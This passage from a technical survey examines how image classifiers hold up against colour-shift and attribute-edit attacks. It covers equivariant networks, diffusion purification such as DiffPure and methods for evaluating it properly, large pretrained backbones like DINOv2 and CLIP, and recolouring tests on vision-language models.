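Each network is more accurate under the change it was designed for but not under the other change, and it loses about 3 points on clean pictures. A network with both properties loses 7 points on clean pictures, probably because Yang and colleagues reduced the number of filters to keep the networks the same size. Augmentation sometimes works better than equivariance. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, AugMix reached 64.5% under lower saturation, while the best equivariant network reached 60.0%.

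Results on Camelyon17 show the benefit of matching a network's equivariance to the expected colour change. This dataset contains tissue images from several hospitals, and their saturation differs because the hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. On images from a hospital not in the training set, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.1%, a hue-equivariant network 72.5% and a saturation-equivariant one 87.9%. Making the saturation-equivariant network equivariant to hue as well lowered its score to 79.1%.

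### Optimized attacks on equivariant networks

Lengyel and colleagues, and both papers by Yang and colleagues, report accuracy under preset or random colour shifts, not under the worst shift for each picture. On Flowers-102, the equivariant network's accuracy without jitter peaks at hue shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, so it must fall below the 33.3% average between those peaks. The 360-angle check suggested earlier for GAT would be much more useful.

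Equivariance doesn't guarantee robustness to ReColorAdv. The built-in rotations turn every colour by the same 120 degrees, while ReColorAdv turns colours by much smaller angles and can treat each one differently. An equivariant network might still resist ReColorAdv better than an ordinary one, but these studies didn't test that, nor did they test the composite attack or equivariant layers combined with L-infinity training. That combination would be worth trying because Lp-robust models are unusually sensitive to brightness, and luminance equivariance addresses that weakness.

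### When colour carries the label

Lengyel and colleagues built an extreme case from handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue. The network had to identify both the digit and its colour, which made 30 classes, some with very few training examples.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% |
| Equivariant, no pooling over hue | 91.4% |
| Equivariant, with pooling over hue | 29.4% |
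| Greyscale input | 24.2% |

The equivariant network without pooling does best because it learns a digit's shape from examples in all three colours and keeps the information about its colour. Pooling and greyscale remove that information, so the network can identify the colour little better than chance, which is one in three. Jitter does no better than pooling.

Most real tasks fall between this and car models. In a second experiment, each digit had a typical hue with random variation around it. The pooled network outperformed the unpooled one once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48 degrees, when colour was no longer informative. A defender whose labels depend on colour, as with ripe fruit or warning lights, can use equivariant layers without pooling to make better use of scarce training data, but shouldn't expect them to resist recolouring.

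## Diffusion purification and how to test it

Greyscale conversion and colour correction each cancel one kind of change before classification, while diffusion purification is a more general filter. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step, to redraw every incoming picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. Redrawing weakens fine pixel noise but leaves broad colour changes almost intact, and in one test it made attribute edits slightly more harmful. Diffusion purification's scores against pixel attacks have also fallen sharply since 2022, as researchers found better ways to attack it.

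### How DiffPure works

Most purifiers build on DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The defender needs only a pretrained diffusion model and an existing classifier, and doesn't have to retrain either. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$, where 0 means no noise and 1 means almost nothing but noise.
2. Shrink the picture's values slightly and add random noise.
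3. Remove the noise gradually, going from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of 0.001.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

The second step turns the incoming picture $x_a$ into

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and $\beta(s)$ is the rate at which the model adds noise at time $s$. As $t^*$ rises, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, and the noise variance $1-\alpha$ grows. Under the usual schedule, in which $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, a $t^*$ of 0.1 gives a variance of about 0.10. Diffusion models scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this noise has a standard deviation of about 41 steps out of 255, five times the usual L-infinity limit.

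The third step follows the equation

$$d\hat x=-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat x+2s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates which small change would make the noisy picture more probable, $dt$ is a small negative time step, and $d\bar w$ is fresh random noise. At $t^*=0.1$ the program takes 100 steps and runs the network in each. The result should look like a natural photograph of the same thing, without the attacker's changes.

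### How much noise to add

More noise hides more of the attack and also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. They also proved a limit on how far the purified picture $\hat x$ can end up from the clean picture $x$, which holds with high probability:

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\epsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\,C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

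The first term is the size of the attacker's change, $\epsilon_a$. The last two terms grow with the noise level, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The limit is tightest at $t^*=0$, when the purifier does nothing and the whole attack remains, so it describes only the harm that noise does. The argument for adding noise depends on the first proof, which doesn't establish how quickly any particular kind of change fades.

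Defenders therefore choose $t^*$ by experiment. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was 0.1 or lower for attacks that change pixel values and 0.15 for StAdv, which moves pixels. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) shows DiffPure leaving part of an attack in place at 0.2 and changing the picture's content at 0.4. The paper's own purifier adds more noise to the regions that matter most to the classifier.

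### Why a colour cast survives

Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to every red value in a 224-by-224 picture. On the scale from −1 to 1, this is about 13 steps out of 255, a light tint. The purifier then adds noise with a variance of 0.16, which corresponds to a $t^*$ of about 0.13. The tint shrinks to

$$\sqrt{0.84}\times0.1\approx0.092$$

The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.4, more than four times the tint. But the tint is the same in all 50,176 pixels, while the noise differs from pixel to pixel and mostly cancels out. Averaged over the red channel, the noise has a standard deviation of

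$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{50{,}176}}=\frac{0.4}{224}\approx0.0018$$

The tint is about 51 times as large, so it stays clearly visible in the noisy picture. The denoising network is unlikely to remove it, because slightly red photographs are natural.

Hiding the tint would take far more noise. The tint would equal one standard deviation of the averaged noise only when $\alpha$ had fallen to about 0.002, at a $t^*$ of about 0.79. That much noise would hide nearly all the detail, and the model would generate a largely new picture.

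Fine pixel noise has no such protection. A change of 8 steps is about 0.06 on this scale, far below the noise in each pixel, and changes in opposite directions cancel when averaged over an area. A program given the exact pattern could still detect it, but the denoising network has learned only what photographs usually look like. Photographs seldom contain such patterns, so the network tends to smooth them away.

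The size of the altered area decides which case applies. This table uses the same shift and the same noise:

| Area shifted by 0.1 | Standard deviation of the averaged noise | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 32 by 32 pixels (a whole CIFAR picture) | 0.0125 | 7.3 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 0.0018 | 51 |

Few recolouring attacks tint the whole picture evenly, but ReColorAdv shifts similar colours in similar ways, so a blue sky or a red car changes as one large area. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours.

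### Tests against colour and attribute edits

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) comes closest to testing colour attacks. It compares purifiers on ImageNet and on ColoredImageNet, a recoloured version whose colours no attacker had optimized. DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured pictures as MAEP, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. Diffusion purification may therefore add errors as well as let a colour change through, because the model may redraw an object wrongly if its colour is rare in the training pictures. Tests that take gradients through the whole purifier are hard to find for ReColorAdv, the composite attack or optimized textures.

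Shapira and colleagues included DiffPure in their September 2026 face-recognition tests, in which the attackers knew the recognition network but not the defense. DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate, the diffusion-based attack that also adds faint noise, but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle. Under the same conditions, adversarial training with StyleAT raised accuracy by up to 50.9 points against DiffPrivate and up to 33.3 points against BoundStyle.

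The contrast fits the colour-cast calculation, because BoundStyle's changes are broader than DiffPrivate's. Purification leaves broad changes in place and also redraws facial details, which may make two photographs of the same person less alike. That would explain the loss, but the study didn't test it.

Shapira and colleagues explain the gain differently, suggesting that purification works when an attack's structure matches how a diffusion model works. The faint noise is a simpler explanation, since JPEG compression and similar filters, which don't use a diffusion model, also helped against DiffPrivate.

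*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) also counts against the idea that purifiers are good at removing edits made by diffusion models. In its CIFAR-10 test, an attacker generated pictures with the purifier's own diffusion model, steering them towards a wrong label. Such pictures are hard to purify because the model treats its own output as natural. Blurring the pictures before purification improved on an earlier purifier by 10% on average.

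Broad changes can defeat DiffPure even when they don't involve colour or attributes. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) introduced an attack whose changes affect many pixels at once and vary slowly between neighbouring pixels. It reduced diffusion purification's accuracy to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) tested the same kind of attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, and accuracy was 0.0% in three trials with 64 CIFAR-10 pictures.

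Nie and colleagues report up to 90.6% robust accuracy in an early test of a classifier that detects eyeglasses on faces. The attacker only added pixel noise, so the score doesn't measure resistance to attribute edits.

### Getting gradients through the purifier

An adaptive attacker needs gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the final label, computed through a hundred or more denoising steps. The standard method stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this method on a related purifier with 1,500 steps. With a single CIFAR-10 image, the graphics card ran out of memory after 150 steps.

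Earlier researchers used shortcuts:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues chose, solves a second equation backwards to estimate the gradient. It needs little memory but isn't exact.
- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier but computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.
- A surrogate, which Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used, takes gradients through a shorter denoising run.
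- *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the run into segments and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate pictures off course.

BPDA is an especially weak attack against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA's approximation, which treats a defense's output as equal to its input, is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression because they change the image little, while a diffusion purifier alters even clean pictures considerably. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

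Gradient checkpointing gives exact gradients with little memory. The program stores only the image after each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. *ADBM* (2024) called the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and used checkpointing in its own attack. Du and colleagues also used it in 2026, and in their measurements it doubled the time and kept memory use constant.

Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. In some, rounding errors made the backward pass run the network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Others ignored the gradient through guidance, a term that some newer purifiers use to keep the output close to the input. A purifier that starts from pure noise uses the input only through guidance, so an attack that ignores this gradient gets almost no information about how to change the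 input.

Kassis and colleagues also question the basic argument for purification, that denoising pulls any picture back towards natural ones. An attack with correct gradients exploits weaknesses in the network that guides each denoising step, so the purifier itself produces pictures that the classifier mislabels.

### Allowing for randomness

DiffPure adds different noise each time it purifies an image, so the same image can get different labels. An attacker has to average gradients over many purifications, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Nie et al. and Du et al. both averaged over 20 purifications, and Kassis et al.'s program can use up to 128.

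Much of DiffPure's apparent strength comes from randomness. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under their attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. The gap was much smaller in the stronger *ADBM* test, where a purifier with random denoising scored 45.8% and one without it scored 41.2%. The purifiers differ, but the comparison suggests that randomness mainly hampered the weaker attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in which the attacker knows the random noise. It finds that purifiers mostly evade the attack's most effective directions and do little to remove the attack.

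Measured robustness also depends on how the tester counts errors. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked picture after 20% of purifications. A tester who purifies it once will count it as correct 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many purifications will almost always be right. But an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that testing with a single purification understates this risk. When Kassis and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if any of several purifications failed, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Majority voting restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks but didn't stop their slowly varying attack.

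Mistakes in counting successes can also make an attack look too strong. If the program stops the first time a purified image is mislabelled, it may record a success that purifying again with fresh noise would undo. Du and colleagues saved the attacked images from their run of DiffAttack and purified each one 50 more times. Accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 46.9% in the original paper.

### What the re-evaluations found

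These scores are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The 2022 test used 512 images and the 2026 tests used 510.

| Test | Source of gradients | Purifications per picture when scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 1 | 70.6% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | BPDA | 50 | 86.1% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | DiffAttack | 50 | 61.6% |
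| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Full gradients | 1 | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Full gradients | 50 | 42.8% |

Attacks using full gradients cut the original score by about 25 points when each image was purified once. The resulting score is lower than the 53.1% that RobustBench lists for TRADES, though the attacks differ. Under L2 attacks, the score fell less, from 78.6% to 70.0%.

On ImageNet with a bound of 4/255, accuracy fell from 40.9% in 2022 to 22% in 2026 with a ResNet-50, and from 44.4% to 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. The 2026 figures cover only 100 pictures. These were easier than average, since the undefended networks labelled 90% of them correctly, so accuracy on all of ImageNet could be even lower.

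Anyone repeating such a test on a different purifier should do the following:

1. Take exact gradients through every step, including any guidance, and check them against ordinary gradients on a run short enough to fit in memory.
2. Average over at least 20 purifications per attack step, and increase the number until accuracy stops falling.
3. Save the final attacked pictures and purify each one again with fresh noise. Du and colleagues found 50 repeats sufficient on CIFAR-10.
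4. Report accuracy for a single purification, for a majority vote, and for an attacker who may resubmit.
5. Run a colour attack and a slowly varying one as well as pixel noise.

The last step can start with edits made against the classifier alone, which takes less compute. Broad edits pass through the purifier nearly unchanged, so these may already succeed, as BoundStyle's did. If they fail, the tester still needs to run the full-gradient version before calling the purifier robust.

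### Clean accuracy and running time

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure lowers the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from about 95% to 89%. Du and colleagues brought it back to 93.3% by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. On ImageNet, a single purification lowers the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from about 76% to 67.8%, and averaging helps less. On the 100 easier pictures, clean accuracy fell from 90% to 75% with one purification and recovered only to 77% with 50.

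Nie and colleagues measured the time for one picture on an Nvidia V100 processor:

| Dataset | Noise level | Without DiffPure | With DiffPure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.055 s | 10.56 s | 190 times |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.062 s | 17.14 s | 276 times |

Purifying an ImageNet image 50 times in sequence would take about 14 minutes. Even one purification is far too slow for a moving car or live video, and Nie and colleagues rule out real-time use.

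Testing also takes a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that its successful attack on a diffusion purifier processed about 16 pictures a day on an Nvidia A100. At that rate, a test on 512 pictures would take 32 days on one A100, which helps explain why most of the samples here are small.

The diffusion model also has to be trained on pictures like those it will purify. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different datasets. Robust accuracy was 35.5% with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 7.7% with one trained on photographs of food. A defender working with medical scans or satellite pictures would probably have to train a diffusion model first, and so lose the method's main convenience.

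### Newer purifiers

Several successors add guidance to the denoising run. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes two of them. GDMP uses guidance to restore the picture after adding noise, and MimicDiffusion is designed to follow the path that a clean picture would have taken. Guidance that keeps the output close to the input should help preserve detail, but it should also make the purifier even more likely to keep a colour cast.

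TARO replaces the single denoising run with repeated small corrections. At each round it adds noise at two or three levels and denoises each version. The heavily noised version yields a smooth picture $u_c$ with less of the attack in it, and the lightly noised one a more detailed picture $u_f$. With two levels, the program moves the image towards

$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. On CIFAR-10 with $\gamma=1.5$, clean accuracy was about 93%. Robust accuracy under L-infinity attack was 88.3% when Wesego and Rooshenas approximated the gradients and 71.1% when they ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 pictures. The attacks and samples differ, but the fall is another reason to distrust approximate gradients.

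A second version adds a model of adversarial changes, learned from attacked pictures. It kept 87.5% accuracy under the full AutoAttack test and 90.1% under the slowly varying attack that reduced DiffPure to zero. This is the best evidence so far that a purifier can resist some broad changes. But part of this protection comes from training on attacked pictures, so it may not extend to kinds of change missing from that training. Wesego and Rooshenas didn't test recolouring, and a lightly tinted photograph looks natural at every noise level that TARO uses.

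## Whether large-scale pretraining helps

A defender can also start from a pretrained backbone, a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection of pictures, and add a small classification layer, or head. The best backbones lose little accuracy when colours change at random. One of them also scores slightly higher than adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unseen attacks, and has much higher clean accuracy. But optimized changes still fool it on most pictures, and its ImageNet-UA score probably overstates its robustness.

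### The case for scale

Meta trained the DINOv2 family of networks on 142 million selected images without labels. The ViT-large version had the best UA2, the benchmark's main score, in Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 tests. The fourth column averages the four texture-like attacks (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Gabor).

| Network | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Texture-like attacks | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
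| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ConvNeXt V2-large, extra data | 87.3% | 19.2% | 23.8% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 22.2% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |

DINOv2 scores 1.9 points higher than the adversarially trained ViT-base on UA2 and 9.3 points higher on clean images, though it is also a larger network. Both models keep about a third of their clean accuracy under attack, so DINOv2's lead under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy.

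DINOv2 and the ViT-base resist different attacks. DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons, but only 14.3% under JPEG, where the ViT-base keeps 52.6%. As described earlier, even random polygons make a ResNet-50 misclassify most pictures, but some newer networks are much more accurate under them. In the same test, an L-infinity-trained Swin-small kept 10.2% accuracy under random polygons and a small ConvNeXt V2 kept 60.7%.

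### Pretraining or size

Kaufmann and colleagues tested two generations of ConvNeXt at the same sizes, which allows a fairer comparison. The second generation adds self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and a new normalization layer.

| Weights | V1 clean | V1 UA2 | V2 clean | V2 UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
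| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

V2 networks score 4.7 to 8.5 points higher on UA2 than V1 networks of the same size, and about a point higher on clean accuracy. The smallest V2 network matches a V1 network three times its size. The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the normalization layer, but it shows that size isn't the only factor.

Training on more pictures seems to matter less. The ConvNeXt V2-large in the first table has the same 198 million weights but was also trained on ImageNet-22K, a collection of about 14 million pictures. This raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and UA2 by only 0.1. A still larger V2 network, trained without the extra pictures, showed no gain from its added size under either of its reported scores, 17.7% in the detailed results and 19.1% in the paper's main text.

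### Why DINOv2's score is doubtful

Taken at face value, a UA2 of 27.7% means DINOv2 mislabels about 72% of attacked pictures, including the roughly 14% it gets wrong without an attack. The true error rate under attack may be higher.

The paper's two tables give different accuracies for DINOv2 under L-infinity noise of 4/255, 27.7% in one and 15.3% in the other. A separate test in the appendix also gives 15.3%, so 27.7% is probably a copying error, perhaps from the UA2 column.

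Even 15.3% overstates the robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues first measured it with PGD, then ran two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, both of which adjust their step size during the attack.

| L-infinity bound | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger attacks | L-infinity ResNet-50, PGD | L-infinity ResNet-50, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 33.8% |
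| 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

Quadrupling the PGD bound lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 2.3 points, which already suggests that the attack was failing for reasons unrelated to the size of the change. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's results were as expected, and the stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by only a few more points.

This matters for UA2 because the eight core attacks also use PGD. DINOv2's JPEG score is the most doubtful, because the JPEG attack resembles pixel noise and the other networks without Lp training score zero or nearly zero against it. If DINOv2's true JPEG accuracy were also zero, its UA2 would fall to 25.9%, level with the adversarially trained ViT-base. If PGD inflated all eight scores by about 15 points, its UA2 would be near 12%, below that of several ConvNeXt V2 networks. The appendix uses stronger attacks only for pixel noise, so DINOv2's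 lead on texture remains unconfirmed.

### Random colour changes

Pretrained networks look much better against changes that nobody has optimized to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* gives 2025 results for 36 networks under random edits that cover the whole colour wheel and a wide range of brightness. The table shows the share of initially correctly classified pictures that the networks misclassified after each change. The figures for paintings, cartoons and other renditions are estimates because these pictures have no matching ordinary photographs.

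| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Random hue | Random brightness | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 14.6% | 10.0% | 56.5% |
| Swin-L | 1.2 million | 86.6% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 31.2% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 80.9% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 17.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 400 million | 70.8% | 17.0% | 12.6% | 11.0% |
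| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 22 billion | 74.1% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned pictures, do best on artistic renditions, probably because web pictures include many drawings and paintings. But OpenAI's CLIP does worse than a ResNet-50 on hue changes, perhaps because captions often name colours and so encourage the network to pay attention to them. A good score on renditions therefore doesn't show that a network resists recolouring.

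The choice of training images matters as well as their number. With the same CLIP ViT-L/14 architecture, random hue changes caused errors on 14.5% of images after training on 2.5 billion examples and 10.8% after training on a filtered set of 2 billion. Swin-L was trained on only 1.2 million images but did better on hue than most of the CLIP networks.

Across all 36 networks, a fitted formula links the average failure rate to the number of training pictures and the number of weights:

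$$\text{failure rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

A tenfold increase in the number of weights is associated with a failure rate 12.5 points lower, compared with only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in training images. These are correlations across networks that also differ in design, and larger networks tend to have more training data. The failure rate is also an average over six kinds of change, only one of which is a plain colour edit.

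None of these edits was optimized against the network, and optimizing can make an attack much stronger, even for hue, which has only one setting. Random hue changes fooled the ResNet-50 here on 14.6% of pictures, while Hsiung and colleagues' optimized hue attack fooled theirs on 34.3%. The gap is wider for attacks with more settings. The small ConvNeXt V2's mean accuracy was 74.7% under random versions of the ImageNet-UA attacks and 12.2% under optimized ones.

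*DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 91.1% on renditions and 71.3% on sketches for its network with 7 billion weights. Its ImageNet-Adversarial test set contains photographs chosen for their difficulty, not images optimized against DINOv3. Good results on these sets don't rule out a newer backbone's accuracy collapsing under AutoAttack, as DINOv2's did.

### New textures and materials

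*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to generate objects with unusual textures, materials and backgrounds, such as a knitted backpack. Unusual textures alone did not reduce the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14, which correctly labelled 94.0% of the pictures with changed textures, compared with 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The researchers then kept only pictures that fooled four chosen networks, three of them versions of CLIP, and had people check that the objects were recognisable. This is selection, which is weaker than optimization because it can only pick from pictures the generator happened to make. It still lowered accuracy sharply on networks that had played no part in the selection:

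| Network | ImageNet | Selected textures | Selected materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 22.9% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The last three are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Their scores aren't comparable with the others because these models chose between only two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. LLaVA scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It processes pictures with a CLIP ViT-L/14 and seems to have inherited that network's mistakes.

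More pretraining data helped somewhat. A ConvNeXt first trained on ImageNet-22K beat one trained only on ImageNet in all three categories, with the largest gain on backgrounds. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on generated pictures that the chosen networks had labelled correctly raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 27.9%, while extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. The gain from generated pictures is probably due in part to the test pictures coming from the same generator.

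### Vision-language models and recolouring

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models on recoloured pictures. They started with 493 pictures, each paired with a question whose answer doesn't depend on colour, and made nine versions of each by shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, in the object the question is about, or in the largest unrelated area. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions.

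The shifts were the same for every model, so again nobody optimized them. InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%. Larger models generally did better, but InternVL2-76B scored only 68.6%, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may score differently.

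A low score also doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to colour. The model may be unable to answer the question even for the original picture, or it may make an occasional random error on one of the ten versions. A model that answered each version correctly with 95% probability, with independent errors, would score only about 60%. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore have helped GPT-4o mainly by making its answers more accurate in general. Comparing each model's accuracy on the original and recoloured pictures would distinguish sensitivity to colour from general inaccuracy.

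### Adversarial training at scale

Combining large-scale training with adversarial training helps most clearly on CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues tested networks trained on 50 million generated images. With an L2 bound of 0.5, such a network reached 51.2% UA2 and 95.2% clean accuracy, the latter 0.6 points below an ordinary network's. Training on the original images with a bound of 1 gave 45.8% UA2 and 82.3% clean accuracy. The smaller bound explains some of the higher clean accuracy, but it would not normally raise UA2, so the UA2 gain probably came from the extra images.

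On ImageNet, L-infinity training raises a ConvNeXt-base's UA2 by 12.6 points but lowers its clean accuracy, while V2's pretraining and new layer raise UA2 by 5.2 points. The two gains may add up, because they come from different attacks. The L-infinity ConvNeXt kept 39.0% accuracy under JPEG and 30.2% under Snow, where the V2 networks score between 0% and 4%. Under Kaleidoscope, it kept only 2.5%, while the two large V2 networks keep 16% to 24%.

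Larger networks also tend to keep more accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, according to a 2023 study by Singh, Croce and Hein that *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites. Lp robustness and UA2 tend to rise together among adversarially trained networks, so the billion-parameter network mentioned earlier, with 71.0% under AutoAttack, might also resist unseen attacks well. Its Lp score doesn't prove that, and is even weaker evidence of how it would handle wide colour changes, under which smaller Lp-robust models performed worse.

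Fine-tuning on altered pictures takes less compute, but the benefit may not extend to new colours. The 2025 study fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with translucent coloured polygons. Masks with 5-sided and 20-sided polygons then caused errors on less than 16% of pictures, compared with 39% and 47% for the ordinary network. But all three networks did worse when the polygons had colours missing from the training data. The masks were fixed, so an attacker who could optimize the colours would probably cause more errors.

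Some users can't retrain the backbone. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that PaliGemma, a vision-language model, relies on a frozen SigLIP encoder, and that adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole model. The paper instead applies Floyd-Steinberg dithering to the input, rounding each pixel to one of a few levels and passing the rounding error to its neighbours. This can break up fine noise, but it is designed to preserve the average colour of an area, so a tint or a recoloured object should pass through almost unchanged, as it does with diffusion purification.

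### What to measure before relying on a backbone

Anyone can download the weights of DINOv2 and many CLIP networks, so a defender should assume that the attacker has the backbone. The table shows how much this access matters in Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer tests, measured by mean accuracy over the eight core attacks on 1,000 pictures.

| Network | Random changes | Optimized against another network | Optimized against this network |
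|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-tiny | 74.7% | 65.3% to 67.7% | 12.2% |
| ViT-small | 69.2% | 53.3% to 60.0% | 6.5% |

Keeping the head secret may offer little protection, because an attacker can optimize a picture to change the backbone's features so that the head receives misleading information. If the backbone is secret, the tester should make the transferred pictures with an adversarially trained network, because in these tests pictures made against an L-infinity-trained Swin did the most damage to every other ordinary network.

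The tests should cover the complete classifier, with its own head and the defender's own pictures, and an ordinary network trained for the same task should go through them too:

1. Measure clean accuracy, then try all 360 whole-degree hue angles on each picture and count it as correct only if every angle gives the right label. This needs no gradients, so it also works on a model available only through an online service.
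2. Run ReColorAdv and at least two texture attacks, such as Wood and Kaleidoscope, with gradients through both the head and the backbone.
3. Repeat the attacks at several bounds and with an optimizer that adjusts its step size, like those in AutoAttack.
4. For a vision-language model, report accuracy on the original pictures separately, and attack the vision encoder directly if its weights are public.
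5. Repeat the tests after any fine-tuning or change of backbone, since the published scores describe a different classifier.
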